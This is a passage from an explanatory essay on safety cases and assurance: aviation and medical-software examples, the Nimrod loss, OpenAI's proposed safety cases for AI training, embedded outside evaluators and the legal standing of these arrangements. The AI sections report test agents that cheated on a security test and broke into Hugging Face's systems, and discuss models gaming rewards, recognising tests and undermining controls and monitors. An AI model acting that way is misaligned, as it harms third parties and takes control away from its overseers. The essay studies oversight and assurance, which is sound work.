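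However, airliners have flown for decades with software approved in this way, and very few accidents have come from code that did not meet its requirements. That record is reassuring about established manufacturers, but it cannot show which of the required practices produced it, or whether a new company that completed the same paperwork would do as well.

So a certifier who reads development records learns about the developers as well as the program. This fits Downer's thesis that aviation regulators end up judging the manufacturer's staff. The Boeing 737 MAX shows why a regulator that relies on those staff also needs a way to detect deception. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the regulator about the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

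### A safety case, step by step

Unlike process certification, a safety case lets developers choose their own methods, but they must argue, with evidence, that this particular system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes such cases as structured and defensible. Safety-critical industries used them long before anyone proposed them for AI. The National Research Council and Jackson describe a similar document, the dependability case, which the hospital could ask for before it buys Scatter.

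The makers first have to state a claim. It should name the property, the conditions and the required level, so "Scatter is safe" is not enough. They might claim that at most one dose in 500 will be wrong when it reaches the patient, provided that the program and the mix of patients stay as they were in the trial.

The claim should be about what happens to the patient, not what the program sends to a pump. Jackson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in 1993. Its designers wanted to stop pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, so the software allowed it only when the wheels were turning. The runway was wet, and the aircraft slid without its wheels turning. The software refused reverse thrust, as specified, while the aircraft ran off the end. If the designers had written the requirement as "only when the aircraft is on the ground", they might have questioned whether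 turning wheels were a good sign of that.

The argument then connects the claim to things the makers can show. A wrong dose reaches a patient only if the program makes a mistake and nobody corrects it. The makers therefore have to show that uncorrected mistakes were rare in the trial and that the trial resembled normal use.

The main evidence is the trial, in which ten wrong doses in 10,000 got past the flags. That puts the upper bound at about 17 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, below the claimed limit of 20. The makers also need records to prove that the hospital is installing the version they tested.

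They then have to list their doubts. One is that the trial assumed a pharmacist would recalculate every flagged dose. Suppose the hospital prepares a fifth of its doses at night, when no pharmacist is on duty. All the program's mistakes then get through at night, and the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%

or 28 in 10,000. The claim is false, even though nothing is wrong with the trial. The makers can limit the claim to daytime use, or the hospital can employ a night pharmacist. Jackson says that a case should point out any assumption it does not justify, so that a certifier can see who is responsible for making it true. Here that is whoever draws up the pharmacists' rota.

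Other doubts come from outside the program. The National Research Council describes emergency units where a dozen devices may be connected to one patient, each designed without regard to the others. Together they form what it calls an accidental system, one that nobody meant to build. If another device slows the patient's heart while Scatter's dose is doing the same, the patient can be harmed even if both are working correctly.

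Finally, somebody independent has to challenge the case. The National Research Council suggests that reviewing it should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to write, and Jackson compares a good case to a mathematical proof, which is hard to construct but easy to check. The comparison fits the arithmetic above, which a reviewer can check in a minute, but she will discover the night shift only if she knows how hospitals work. The makers of Cluster could have written a tidy case that never mentioned kidney patients, and an assessor who checked only what was on the page would have approved it.

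### Nimrod and the safety case as paperwork

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers and that careful work would have found them. Most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a form to complete. BAE Systems, the contractor that wrote much of it, left many hazards unresolved and did not make this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, failed to check the work properly.

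The failure began with the task of arguing that the aircraft was safe, because someone given that task will tend to look for evidence that it is. Leveson has made the same criticism of safety cases in general. Haddon-Cave proposed calling them "risk cases" and wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written mainly by the people who run the equipment.

Later methods make searching for doubts part of writing a safety case. In Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2020, the people writing the case record "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a step in the argument might be wrong. They must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. They can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. Someone writing a counter-case for Scatter would begin by asking how a patient could get a wrong dose despite the flags, and would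 soon notice the missing night pharmacist.

Other methods address the timing of the safety case, which for the Nimrod came after the aircraft had been in service for decades. Chance and colleagues describe AMLAS, a method for machine learning in which developers build the safety argument in six stages alongside the component and return to earlier stages when they learn something new. They also mention UL 4600, a standard that guides developers of fully automated vehicles through writing a safety case.

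A list of defeaters can also become paperwork if a company records many easy doubts and omits the one that matters. Littlewood and Strigini's complaint about prescribed practices also applies to safety cases, whose supporters ought to show that systems approved this way have fewer accidents. Until they do, a regulator can at least ask how often reviews have led a developer to change the system or withdraw a claim, because reviews that never do so are probably a formality.

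### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, a goal the company called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

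The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, repeatedly attack their own containment to find gaps, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and decide how much test recognition would block further work.

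Most of these are practices, like the ones DO-178B requires. A company could follow them all without showing how likely an agent is to escape. To turn them into a safety case, the company would have to state a claim about escapes, explain how the practices support that claim, and list the ways they might not.

The challenge comes mainly from senior managers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several of them should review each case, such as a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them should be able to stop the run. The managers in charge of the run should also answer for the case in their performance reviews. If three reviewers each independently catch half of the bad cases, together they will catch seven out of eight. But these managers share an employer, a timetable and much of their information, so they may all miss the same problem,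 which would be a common-cause failure.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to the public, and it had concluded that advanced models should be trained without live internet access. These changes make the company's approach more credible than the September proposal alone did, but outsiders still need a way to check them.

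### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The agreements that followed differ a good deal:

| Evaluator | Work and access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six staff, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but not to customer data or model architecture | Its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly |
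| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with agreed limits on access | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Nothing on models that only OpenAI uses |

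Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the details of Anthropic's agreements. The details of OpenAI's come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI has also signed an agreement for METR to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and another with Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models and will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

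Apollo Research's work comes closest to challenging a safety case. It will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' controls, that tough tests do not lead them to do so, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Apollo Research must also report the questions it could not assess, so readers will have a list of doubts from someone other than the developer.

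One of the terms lets the agreement produce evidence even when OpenAI refuses to cooperate. Apollo Research can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo Research can report the refusal. If readers learned that OpenAI had declined ten times, they would have a reason for doubt without learning any confidential information.

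Critics say OpenAI has not kept its promise. Thezvi welcomed the evaluations but pointed out that they are short, that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo Research speaks to. This matters more than the length of the evaluations, because an evaluator most needs to meet any employee who had doubts about a safety case, and the company may have good or bad reasons to send someone else.

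Evaluators can also have a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may do the work honestly, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether it wrote a mild report because the model is safe or because it wants to keep Anthropic as a customer.

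Even a fully independent evaluator has limited tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the settings where the tests took place (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Embedded evaluators' extra time should help, but they will still examine only a sample.

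### What the companies have to do

Few of these arrangements are binding by law:

| Arrangement | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, since August 2025, though companies may choose whether to sign the code of practice that explains how to comply |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Yes, since January 2026; large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents |
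| White House accord of September 2026 | No |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | No, they are company policy |
| Agreements with embedded evaluators | Only on the companies and evaluators that signed, and only for what they agreed |

In the White House accord, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its four agreements towards that pledge. A voluntary promise can give some grounds for trust, because a company that publicly breaks it loses something. But the company can also reinterpret the promise, as critics say OpenAI has done with employee-level access.

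A published promise may have some legal force if a court or regulator finds that it misled people, and companies also face ordinary lawsuits. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The court can examine evidence that a voluntary evaluator might never see, but only after the incidents have happened.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a more specific proposal from OpenAI's leaders, under which developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. The proposal does not settle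 who would enforce this.

It would also need a measure of capability that rival companies could share. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. It has published its own models' scores to encourage others to adopt the measure. But the scores come from the company's internal code, so nobody outside can verify them, and its chief scientist concedes that they are hard to compare between laboratories. A legal limit set in those terms would look objective, but it would depend on scores that each company reports for itself.
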